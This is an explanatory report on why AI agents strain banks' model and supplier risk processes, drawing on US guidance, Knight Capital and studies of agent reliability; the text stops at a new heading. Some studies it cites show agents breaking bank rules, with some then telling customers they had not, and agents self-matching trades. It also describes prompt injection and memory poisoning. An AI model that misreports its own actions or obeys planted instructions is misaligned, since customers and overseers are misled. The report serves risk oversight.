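# Why AI agents that act at machine speed strain banks' model risk and third-party risk management

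## How do banks review models and suppliers?

Model risk management (MRM) is how a bank lists, tests, approves and monitors the models it relies on, such as a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Third-party risk management (TPRM) is how it chooses, contracts with, monitors and leaves outside suppliers, from payment processors to cloud companies. The bank is responsible when a bad model misprices thousands of loans or a supplier's outage locks customers out of their accounts. Both processes depend largely on people to read documents, run tests, hold meetings and sign approvals.

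Banks developed these routines before AI agents came into use. An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model, plans steps, uses tools and takes actions with limited human involvement. When a card payment looks suspicious, a conventional fraud model gives it a score, say 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an analyst or a fixed rule determines what happens next. An agent might instead pull up the customer's recent purchases, freeze the card, message the customer, interpret the reply, lift the freeze and refund a fee. Staff can later compare the model's score with what turned out to be fraud, but by the time anyone reviews the agent's actions, they have already changed the customer's account.

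Most of these agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that an outside company usually supplies. A single agent can therefore raise issues for both MRM and TPRM.

### Who does the checking

Banks divide the work of controlling risk among three groups, which the industry calls the three lines of defence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, describes them in *Internal and External Audits* (2016), a booklet for its examiners. The first line is the frontline units whose business creates the risk, such as a lending desk or a payments team. The second line, often called "independent risk management", is separate from those units and assesses how they handle their risks. The third line, internal audit, judges whether the policies, people and control systems of the other two work.

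The lending business owns a bank's credit model and is responsible for how its staff use it. A validation team in the risk department tests the model. Auditors check whether the validation happened on time and whether the validators had the authority to object, but they generally do not repeat the tests. The board of directors oversees all three and decides how much risk the bank will accept.

### From inventory to annual review

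For fifteen years, American banks took their understanding of MRM from one document, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2011), issued by the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve letter number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has one component that brings in data and assumptions, one that processes them, and one that translates the estimates into useful business information in a report for somebody to read.

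A bank's review begins with a firm-wide inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. One party maintains this inventory, though each business line may also keep its own. Each entry records the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned validations, and the period for which the bank expects the model to remain valid. The bank can set that period reliably only if it can estimate in advance how long a test result will hold.

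The bank then decides how closely to review each model. The Federal Reserve and OCC tied the rigour of the review to a model's complexity and its materiality, meaning how heavily business decisions depend on its output. Many banks express that judgement as a risk tier, such as high, medium or low. A model used in capital planning gets deeper testing than a minor forecasting tool.

Developers gather evidence that the model works. They state its purpose, explain its theory and mathematics, and show that the data resemble the bank's own portfolio. They also test it with extreme inputs and unusual market conditions to find where it breaks down. If another model uses its results, they evaluate the effect on that model too.

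The next step is validation, which is independent testing of whether a model is sound and works as intended for its approved use. Validators should generally be people who did not help build the model, do not use it and have no stake in the result. Developers may run some of the tests if an independent party critically reviews their work and does additional testing. Validators assess conceptual soundness, or whether the design, assumptions and data make sense, and compare the model's outputs with what actually happened. For instance, a trading desk's value-at-risk model forecasts a range of likely losses, and validators can count how often actual losses exceeded that range and check whether those days were clustered.

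These reviews rest on a principle that the agencies call "effective challenge", which they define as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Reviewers need the right incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the model launching on time has the wrong incentives, however skilled they are, and one whom the head of trading can safely ignore lacks the influence to get a model changed.

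If validators find significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should not use it, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are resolved. Risk-control staff have the authority to restrict a model. They can also grant a temporary exception to the usual procedure, with a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on use in the meantime.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether an approved model still performs as expected, starting on the first day of real use. Staff confirm that data feeds remain accurate, that only approved people can alter the code and that a log captures every change. They compare the model's output with that of alternative models or with outside data. They also study overrides, cases where a user set the model's output aside, because a high rate of overrides often means the model needs rebuilding. Studying overrides is useful only where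 a person sees the output before it takes effect. The agencies set no single frequency for monitoring, which should suit the nature of the model, the arrival of new data and the size of the risk.

The agencies said banks should review each model at least once a year, and more often if warranted, to determine whether it works as intended and whether the existing validation is enough. The reviewers may simply affirm the earlier work. The agencies also called it good practice to repeat the full validation "at some fixed interval" but did not specify how long the interval should be. A material change to the model calls for validation regardless of the schedule.

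Many banks took the guidance to be stricter than it was. In an October 2025 bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2025), the OCC wrote that some people had taken the "fixed interval" to mean a year, and that even small, uncomplicated banks had run full validations annually or set up in-house modelling teams. The OCC said its guidance does not require community banks, those with up to $30 billion in assets, to validate their models every year. It also promised not to criticise a community bank solely for the frequency or scope of validation that the bank had reasonably chosen.

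### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC announced it in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The table compares the old and new guidance on the points that matter most for agents.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Validation before first use | Yes, in proportion to risk; where that is not feasible, the bank documents the gap and adds other controls | "Generally"; an urgent business need may justify earlier use, with limits or closer monitoring |
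| Periodic review | At least annually for each model | No interval |
| Full validation | Good practice at some fixed interval, length unstated | No interval; timing depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and the data |
| Ongoing monitoring | From first use, at a frequency that suits the model and the risk | Yes, at a frequency that suits the model, new data and materiality |
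| Banks in view | All, with less work for simpler ones | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

According to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance also drops the term "model owner", much of the detail on development and validation, and the board's explicit duties. It keeps the core of the method: effective challenge, an inventory, validation, monitoring and an audit function that checks the process. A bank may only need to identify the models it judges immaterial and watch for changes in their materiality.

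SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models in its third footnote, which describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and so "not within the scope of this guidance". Generative AI here means models that produce text, images or code. AI that is neither generative nor agentic stays in scope, so the guidance covers a machine-learning credit score but not an agent that reads the score and acts on it. The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any system the guidance leaves out.

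Agents would fit SR 26-2's definition of a model poorly even without the footnote that excludes them, because the definition covers complex methods that produce quantitative estimates, and a refund or a frozen card is not an estimate. SR 11-7 also left more qualitative approaches outside its definition, likewise in its third footnote, but still called for a rigorous control process for them. SR 26-2 explicitly excludes agents without setting out a control process for them. In April, the OCC said the agencies would soon issue a request for information on model risk management, with particular attention to banks' use of AI, including agents.

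How much freedom this gives a bank is debatable. Under SR 26-2, supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but the agencies can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and monitors its agents, whatever the guidance covers. The two footnotes support that reading, because the agencies have withdrawn a method for answering the question while the general duty to run a safe bank remains.

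The article's other main point is weaker. It contrasts the individual models and named owners of SR 11-7 with networks of agents, in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input and errors spread. Accountability does differ, since a chain of agents may cross several departments. But the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks in 2011 to assess aggregate risk, including interactions and dependencies among models, and SR 26-2 keeps that advice. Banks have therefore had to consider for years how one model feeds another, though they have less practice with chains in which no person reads the intermediate results.

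### The life cycle of a supplier

The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), from the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC, is the current US guidance on bank suppliers. It covers any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, even without a contract or payment, and has no exclusion for AI. It therefore covers an agent that a bank buys from a software company, though the model guidance does not. If the bank builds the agent itself on another company's foundation model, the third-party guidance covers its relationship with that company, but neither text has guidance specifically for the bank's own work on the agent.

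Some banks have the business lines that use suppliers manage the risks from them, while others centralise this work in compliance, information security, procurement or risk management. In either case, management designs and runs the process, and the board is ultimately responsible for oversight. Banks should put more effort into riskier supplier relationships, especially those that support "critical activities", whose failure could expose the bank to significant risk or seriously affect its customers, finances or operations. Each bank decides which of its activities are critical.

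The agencies describe a cycle of five stages:

1. **Planning.** Before entering a relationship, the bank works out why it wants the service, what could go wrong, how much activity the supplier will handle and how it would move the work elsewhere. For a critical activity, the board or one of its committees may approve the plan.
2. **Due diligence.** Specialists in areas such as compliance, technology and law examine the supplier before the bank selects it. They look at its finances, experience, security tests, recovery plans and independent audit reports, and at how far it relies on subcontractors.
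3. **Contract.** The bank negotiates performance measures, rights to audit, notice of security breaches, rules on subcontracting and terms for leaving. Lawyers may review the draft, and the board may approve contracts for higher-risk work.
4. **Ongoing monitoring.** For as long as the relationship lasts, staff read performance reports, meet the supplier and test the bank's own controls. Sometimes they test the supplier's controls directly.
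5. **Termination.** When a contract expires or a supplier falls short, the bank moves the activity to another supplier, takes it in-house or stops it. It recovers or destroys its data and closes the supplier's access to its systems.

Banks do their planning, due diligence and negotiation before the service starts, so they assess the supplier as it was then. The agencies advise banks to reassess each relationship periodically, to review signed contracts and to consider renegotiating when new risks appear. They also warn that experience with a supplier is no substitute for due diligence on the specific activity. A bank that has used a company's accounting software for ten years still has to examine the same company's payments agent.

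Some suppliers refuse site visits or will not share information a bank asks for, and a small bank may have little bargaining power against a large technology company. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC expect the bank to document what it could not find out, understand the risk and look for a remedy, such as other sources of information, extra controls or a different supplier. Banks may pool their due diligence through an industry body, but each must still judge the results against its own use of the service.

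At the contract stage, the agencies caution against performance measures that reward volume or speed without regard to accuracy, which is an easy mistake to make with AI agents because speed is their selling point. The agencies also suggest that suppliers give notice of significant strategic or operational changes. Their examples are business events such as mergers, new subcontractors and departures of key staff, and don't include a new version of the underlying AI model. A bank that wants notice of new versions would do well to require it in the contract.

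A supplier's model is subject to both processes. Under SR 11-7, the vendor was expected to provide evidence of how it had developed and tested the model, and the bank was expected to validate its own use of it. Vendors often keep their code secret, so validators relied more on varying the inputs and comparing the outputs with those of other models. They also monitored results on the bank's own customers, and the bank kept a contingency plan in case the vendor withdrew the product. SR 26-2 retains the principle in a few sentences. Its footnote on agents applies to bought models as well as those built in-house, so a bank that uses these techniques on a supplier's agent does so by choice.

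On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed replacing the 2023 guidance, so the five-stage cycle may not last. According to the National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the agencies concluded that people had applied the guidance as a checklist, with heavy oversight of relationships that posed little risk. Their draft has four components: risk identification and assessment, risk oversight, acceptance of remaining risk, and governance. A relationship would count as higher-risk only if a failure could do serious harm and had a material likelihood of doing so. That likelihood is hard to estimate for products with a short record, such as agents.

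Under the draft, a bank would not be presumed to have to oversee subcontractors directly just because its supplier uses them. The bank would work through its supplier instead, which matters for an agent whose foundation model comes from a company the bank has no contract with. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises in *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) that banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December 2026, as Newsroom America reported in *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance stays in effect until they adopt a final version.

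### Monitoring between reviews

The guidance provides for monitoring both suppliers and models between annual reviews. The 2023 text allows banks to monitor suppliers on a "periodic or continuous basis", with more monitoring for critical activities. Both versions of the model guidance call for monitoring after approval. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that if a credit model fails to keep up with changes in underwriting, a bank can make costly decisions before anyone notices that the model has deteriorated. They recommended early-warning measures for models whose forecasts take a long time to prove right or wrong, starting very shortly after the models are introduced.

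Agents therefore differ from older models in degree, because more can happen between checks. Much of the monitoring described in these texts consists of reports, meetings and comparisons with later outcomes, and its speed depends on the staff who do it. That speed suits a model of loan defaults, whose errors emerge over months as borrowers miss payments. But an agent that wrongly lifts card freezes can repeat the error on every case in its queue before the next monitoring report is due.

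## How much can go wrong between two reviews?

The cost of an agent's mistake depends on how quickly the agent repeats it and how long the bank takes to end it. A rough estimate is:

expected loss ≈ actions per minute × error rate × cost per error × (minutes to detect + minutes to stop)

"Actions per minute" counts only the actions that can cause the loss, such as refunds paid, not the agent's intermediate steps. "Error rate" is the share of those actions that are wrong while the fault lasts, which may be far higher than the rate the bank measured in testing. "Cost per error" is the average loss after the bank has recovered what it can, plus the cost of correcting the error. "Minutes to detect" is the time from the first wrong action until a person or an automatic check recognises a problem, and "minutes to stop" is the time from then until the wrong actions cease. Because the two times are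 added, a bank that can shut an agent down in one minute gains little if it takes a month to notice the fault.

### A refund agent with a 2% fault

In an invented example, a bank's refund agent makes 30 refunds a minute, day and night, averaging $80 each. The agent's supplier updates the underlying model, and from then on 2% of the refunds are wrong, perhaps because the agent has begun to return fees that customers owed. The bank recovers none of the money. Of the 43,200 refunds the agent makes each day, 864 are wrong, which costs the bank about $69,000 a day.

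| Time until the errors stop | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 | $480 |
| 1 hour | 36 | $2,880 |
| 1 day | 864 | $69,120 |
| 30 days | 25,920 | $2,073,600 |
| 1 year | 315,360 | $25,228,800 |

The rows differ only in how long the same fault lasts. The last row shows what the bank would lose if only an annual review could find the error. Ongoing monitoring should find it much sooner, but with a monthly report the bank would still lose about $2.1 million.

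Speed is only part of the explanation. A clerk with the same 2% error rate who made 12 refunds an hour over an eight-hour shift would lose the bank about $154 a day. It would take 450 such clerks to match the agent's volume, and they could lose the bank just as much if a mistake in their manual misled them all. But one model update can change every copy of an agent at once, while 450 people rarely start making the same mistake in the same minute, and some of them would probably query the new instruction.

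The formula works best for frequent, small, similar errors, and it holds constant some quantities that can change. Cost per error depends on what the agent can reach. According to JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026), the potential damage grows when an agent combines untrusted inputs, access to sensitive data and authority to act outside the bank. The number of actions can also rise during a fault. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), warns of "repeated or compounding retries". For example, if a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, an agent that tries again pays twice. Expected loss is also an average, so a rare error that exposes every customer's records may add little to it and still do the bank lasting harm.

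### Why detection is slow

An agent can pay a refund in seconds, but the evidence that the refund was wrong usually comes later and from somebody else. A customer wrongly refused a refund may complain within days, but one who receives $80 too much has little reason to call. Banks also rely on reconciliation, which compares two sets of records that should agree, often at the end of a day or a month. This catches a payment with no matching entry in the accounts, but misses a refund that the agent recorded correctly and should never have made.

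Reviewers could instead check refunds at random. At a 2% error rate, they would need to check 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong refund. The agent makes that many in five minutes, far faster than people can review them. Finding one wrong refund also may not show that the update made the agent worse, if the agent already made occasional mistakes. If its normal error rate was 1%, reviewers would need a sample of roughly 800 to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if it hadn't changed.

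Banks have fallen behind their own transactions before. Between 2002 and 2005, trading in over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that firms agree directly with each other instead of on an exchange, grew faster than large banks and securities dealers could process it. Staff confirmed the trades by hand, a backlog built up, and errors became more likely to go unnoticed. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, recalled the episode in *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, a 2024 speech on AI and financial stability. He added that firms had put off fixes partly for fear that slower transactions would lose them business.

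### The comparison with electronic trading

Hsu compared AI mainly with electronic trading, which he divided into three phases. Computers first gave traders information such as prices and forecasts. They then became "co-pilots" that helped traders act faster and follow more complex strategies. Finally they became agents that bought and sold by themselves, following instructions that programmers had written. Hsu thought AI was following the same path, with the risks of weak controls rising steeply at each phase. He proposed "gates" between the phases, where a bank would pause until it had the right controls and had settled who was accountable. He argued that banks should choose these gates in advance because competitive pressure tends to make it hard to recognize, at the time, that growth should slow.

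A trading algorithm in Hsu's third phase carries out fixed instructions, while an AI agent works out many of its own steps, so the comparison is useful mainly for its record of accidents. A gate controls entry to a phase but does little about what changes afterwards. The best-documented accident in automated trading began with a routine software update at a firm that had automated its order handling years earlier.

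### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker whose trades, for itself and its customers, made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The following account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

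Knight's order router, SMARS, split customer orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Knight wrote new code for the router to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August, and began installing the code in stages on 27 July. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

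The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, and had not retested the function. Any flagged order that reached the eighth server would therefore start Power Peg, which would keep running after the order was filled.

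The first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system sent to Knight's staff from about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million a minute and $115 a trade.

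Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one account as the market opened, so Knight spent most of the 45 minutes finding the cause and stopping it. The account mixed positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades, sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits that applied, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also lagged when volume was heavy. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. At the morning's average pace, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million every second.

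Knight had no procedure to guide staff in such an incident. Its technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That set off Power Peg on those servers as well. So the error rate in the formula can rise while people are trying to lower it.

Knight's periodic reviews had not prevented any of this. The chief executive had signed the annual certification of the firm's market controls in March 2012, less than five months earlier. According to the SEC, Knight never considered in its reviews whether the router might malfunction or whether the firm needed controls on installing new code. In October 2011 another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and the firm's fixes covered only that system. More frequent reviews of the same kind would probably have changed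 little. The faulty installation was only days old, so most review schedules would have missed it, but a reviewer could have found the missing limits at any time for at least a year.

### The market access rule

The SEC had already written a rule against this kind of accident. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and the first requirements took effect in July 2011. Some brokers had been letting customers send unfiltered orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, a practice known as naked access. By one estimate, naked access made up 38% of average daily US share trading.

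The adopting release, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, includes a calculation much like the one for the refund agent. An algorithm places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If it malfunctions and nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The loss would be smaller than the value of the orders. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and at the same ratio the SEC's algorithm would lose about $50 million. The SEC wrote that checks before the trade could prevent this by blocking the unintended orders before they reach the exchange. It considered controls inadequate if they did not apply before the trade.

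Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker must have controls reasonably designed to reject an order that:

- would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- falls outside appropriate limits on price or size, either alone or together with others over a short period;
- looks like a duplicate;
- breaks a regulatory requirement that applies before an order goes in, or is for a security that the person may not trade.

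Surveillance staff must also receive reports of completed trades immediately. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, though a narrow exception lets it hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker. The rule also requires a slower kind of review, in which the broker must examine its controls at least once a year and its chief executive must certify them.

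Most of Knight's checks acted on orders before they reached the router, but the fault was inside the router. One price limit did cover the router's orders, but it excluded those that arrived before the market opened for the day's first auction, as the 212 orders had. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### What carries over to AI agents

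The position of the check carries over best. The check belongs after the agent and immediately before the action takes effect, and the agent must not be able to change it. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review of automated investing, proposes this division for trading agents, with one part of the system estimating what to buy and sell but unable to alter the limits. The requirement of exclusive control also carries over. The SEC had found that some brokers relied on their customers' assurances about risk controls, and a bank that relies on a supplier's assurances about an agent is in much the same position.

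Simulations suggest that such limits work on AI agents that trade. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) put 400 simulated agents in one market. Combining hard limits with a fast response path removed the crashes that the agents caused or amplified, with all three AI models tested. The paper also recommends that when many agents trade the same stock, an agent that breaches a limit should stop trading and keep its position, since selling could push the price down further.

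A written instruction is less reliable than a limit. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran 1,680 simulated trading sessions with two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Every conduct alert came from a self-match, in which an agent's buy order meets its own sell order. Automatic checks that rejected such orders eliminated the alerts, though one version reduced the trades Sonnet completed on both sides of the market by about 15%. A reminder about proper conduct lowered Sonnet's alert rate, but it made Haiku trade less without a detectable drop in alerts. Self-matches are unusually easy for a program to recognise, however, so the checks' success is weak evidence that they would catch vaguer kinds of misconduct. Nandi and colleagues also warn that an absence of alerts does not show that an agent complies with the rules.

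Knight also lacked a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A bank could add a similar check to its refund agent, matching each refund to a customer's claim and blocking a second payment on the same claim. This would catch runaway repetition like Knight's, where the router made some 19,000 trades for every customer order.

Such checks would mostly miss the 2% fault in the refund example. A program can instantly compare an order's price and size with the market, but the amount of a refund doesn't show whether it was owed. The wrong refunds average $80, like the right ones, so a cap of $500 per refund would stop almost none of them. A cap on the daily total would do little better. The agent pays out about $3.5 million a day, and if the wrong refunds come on top of the proper ones, they raise that total by only about 2%, which could easily be mistaken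 for the effect of a busy day. To find them, someone or something has to read each customer's case and judge whether the bank owed the money.

Other actions have no monetary amount. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety and security, describes workplace agents that act through email, calendars, customer records, web browsers and computer code. One malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads can lead it to contact huge numbers of people, delete data or misuse passwords. A broker can add up its orders and compare the total with its capital, but a bank has no common unit for emails sent, cards frozen and records opened. The bank can limit the number of each, but this doesn't show whether any of them was right.

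Harm can also come from a sequence of permitted actions. JPMorganChase points out that an agent may combine individually authorised steps into a result that nobody intended. An agent might change a customer's phone number, reset the password and then send a payment. Each step is routine, but together they look like account theft. The market access rule does consider orders together, over a short period or against a capital limit, but those orders are all of one kind.

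Some losses involve no errors, so the formula would put them at zero. In a bank run, for example, every transfer could be correct, authorised and within its limit. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a speech on 16 November 2026 that even legitimate agents acting for bank customers could speed up a run and overwhelm traditional safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. An agent might spot a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at the bank and move its customer's money at once. If many customers used similar agents, the run could unfold within minutes, faster than banks manage their cash or regulators can intervene, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026).

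## Why does an agent's validation go out of date?

A validation report describes a system as it was when validators tested it. The bank can keep relying on the report while the system stays the same, staff use it for its approved purpose, and the bank can still compare its outputs with earlier outputs or with what later happened. A credit scorecard meets these conditions fairly well. Its formula stays fixed until a developer changes it, the lending desk uses it for one kind of loan, and the bank can eventually compare every score with whether the borrower repaid or defaulted.

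Agents meet the conditions less well. Sharma (2026), who leads model risk work at Citigroup, argues in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* that standard validation methods suit models that stay stable between reviews, and that an adaptive system can change materially without anyone formally redeveloping it. The 2011 guidance already called for fresh validation after a material change, and ongoing monitoring was one of its pillars, as *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in claiming that the guidance implicitly assumes stable, auditable outputs from one review to the next. The difficulty with agents is more practical, because a bank's change process usually starts when someone at the bank proposes a change, and many changes to an agent start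 elsewhere.

### What exactly is the bank validating?

An agent is a foundation model plus the parts a bank or supplier builds around it. A prompt gives the model standing instructions. Tools are programs the model can call, for example to look up an account or pay a refund. Memory carries information from one case to the next, and connections link the agent to databases, outside services and other agents.

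The parts of an agent can change separately. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that editing a prompt can change an agent's purpose without triggering a model change in the bank's records. The agent also picks its tools as it works, so nobody can write down its exact sequence of actions in advance. Two runs can reach the same correct refund through different steps, which makes it less obvious what a validator should compare.

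*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested how much the harness matters, meaning the software that determines what a model sees, which tools it can call and who checks its actions. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, built a simulated retail bank with a 40-section manual and gave 156 cases to each of four models that a bank could run on its own computers. In one case, a customer asks to cancel a loan 15 days after signing, when the limit is 14. Each model handled every case in five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations, and a program scored the agents' actions.

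Averaged over the four models, the share of correct cases ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% depending on the harness. For one of them, a Qwen model, it ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%. That model was the most compliant of the four when a second copy of it reviewed its actions, and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having the whole manual in its prompt. Another model's results barely changed. The test of whether harnesses affect models differently fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the changes in ranking are only suggestive. But the Qwen result is solid, and it is enough to support Huyut's recommendation that banks validate a model and its harness as a pair.

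Huyut also found that in 26% of violations, the agent took a forbidden action and then told the customer that it had not. A validator who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal, so validators should test the log of actions.

### Random variation

Foundation models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent can handle the same case differently on two occasions. A test that ran each case only once was therefore weak from the start, and a later test can give different results even though nothing has changed. This randomness does not itself make a validation out of date.

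Agents often succeed at a task on some attempts and fail on others. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a computer-operating agent running on GPT-5, which OpenAI has since superseded, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that reliability improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released over two years.

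Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. A task scores 0 if half its runs succeed, 0.36 if 80% do, and 1 if all or none do.

A validator who checks only for consistency can approve a useless system. In an extreme example from *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026), a small open model with its randomness turned off produced identical records in every run on 32 real credit applications. It approved all 32, including 12 that an earlier scorecard had denied.

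A bank cannot always turn off a model's randomness. The usual way is to set the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it pick the most likely word each time. With that setting, a small model on Han's own computer gave its usual answer in all 320 runs, while a Claude Haiku model on the supplier's servers gave a different answer once in 320 runs. Claude Opus 5 does not accept the setting, and once in 960 runs it referred a clear credit approval for further review.

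Han offers these as counterexamples, since one deviation is too few to estimate a rate. But the refund agent handles 43,200 cases a day, so even one deviation in 1,000 would affect about 43 customers daily.

### Changes to components

A new version of the foundation model is the most obvious event that can make a validation obsolete. Han gave the same prompts and 32 invented cases to four successive versions of Claude Opus released over 185 days. The cases covered lending, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio management. The second release gave the same usual decision as the first on every case, but later releases' agreement with the first fell to 29 of 32. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy", and the third and fourth releases differed from the first on different cases.

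The sample of 32 cases is small, and some of the three changes may have been improvements. Even so, the old test results are for a system that the bank no longer runs. If releases came about two months apart, five or six would fall between annual reviews.

Conventional models show a similar effect. Han fitted an ordinary credit model to 5,808 records and then refitted it to 7,745, with the same code and cut-offs. A standard measure of how well it ranked borrowers hardly changed (0.7901 and then 0.7899), yet 23 of 1,937 test applicants received a different decision. One applicant's risk score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing the 0.55 cut-off and changing a denial to a referral. In any model, individual decisions can therefore change even when average accuracy barely does. A bank chooses when to refit its own scorecard, but a supplier may replace the foundation model behind an agent on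 the supplier's schedule.

A bank may be able to keep using one dated version for a while. Han warns that a fixed version name does not guarantee that everything on the supplier's servers stays the same, though the experiments found no case of a supplier silently replacing a fixed version.

A bank's own changes can also make a validation out of date. Using the same small model and the same 32 invented cases, Han compared a single agent with a chain of ten, in which some agents gathered information, others assessed it and the last one decided. With the randomness turned off, the two arrangements reached the same usual decision in only 16 of the 32 cases. The roles that Han gave the ten agents partly explain the direction of the changes, so the figure does not apply to other chains. But the experiment shows that rearranging agents can amount to a change of policy, even when the model and the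 bank's written rules stay the same.

Changing an agent's permissions can change what it is able to do without changing how well it performs. Michael Hsu, formerly of the OCC, and colleagues describe an agent in a test environment that can only read data (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*). The same product with live access to the bank's systems poses a different risk, and validating one provides little evidence about the other.

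### Changes in inputs

An agent's surroundings can change while all its components stay the same. For example, customers may ask about a new product, a database may start writing dates differently, or fraudsters may invent a new story. Scorecards face such changes too, but they take a fixed list of numbers, and staff can chart how each one shifts over time. Agents read free text, documents and replies from other systems, which are much harder to chart.

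Rabanser and colleagues propose testing for this in advance. They run a set of tasks normally, then again with reworded requests, reordered data fields, or tools that time out. The score is the second success rate divided by the first, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 81% when requests are reworded scores 0.9. The method covers only the changes that testers think of.

When an agent has memory, ordinary use can change its inputs. In one of Huyut's harnesses, the agent also received 80 harmless entries of customer history from 2018 to 2026, and violations rose from 9.6% to 11.1%, a small but statistically significant increase. If a bank validates an agent with an empty memory, the agent may behave slightly differently a year later, even though nobody has edited anything.

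An agent's compliance also depends on what it retrieves. When Huyut's agents had to search for the rules, violations occurred in 17.1% of conversations where the search missed the relevant section and 10.3% of those where it found one. A bank that reorganises its manual could change how often the search finds the relevant section, and therefore how often the agent breaks the rules.

In its letter to the Financial Stability Board, JPMorgan Chase lists several kinds of malicious input, including instructions hidden in material the agent reads, manipulated tool results, and false information planted in the agent's memory. Attackers look for inputs that the validators missed, so a sample of past customer requests is a poor guide to what attackers will try.

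### Errors that compound over many steps

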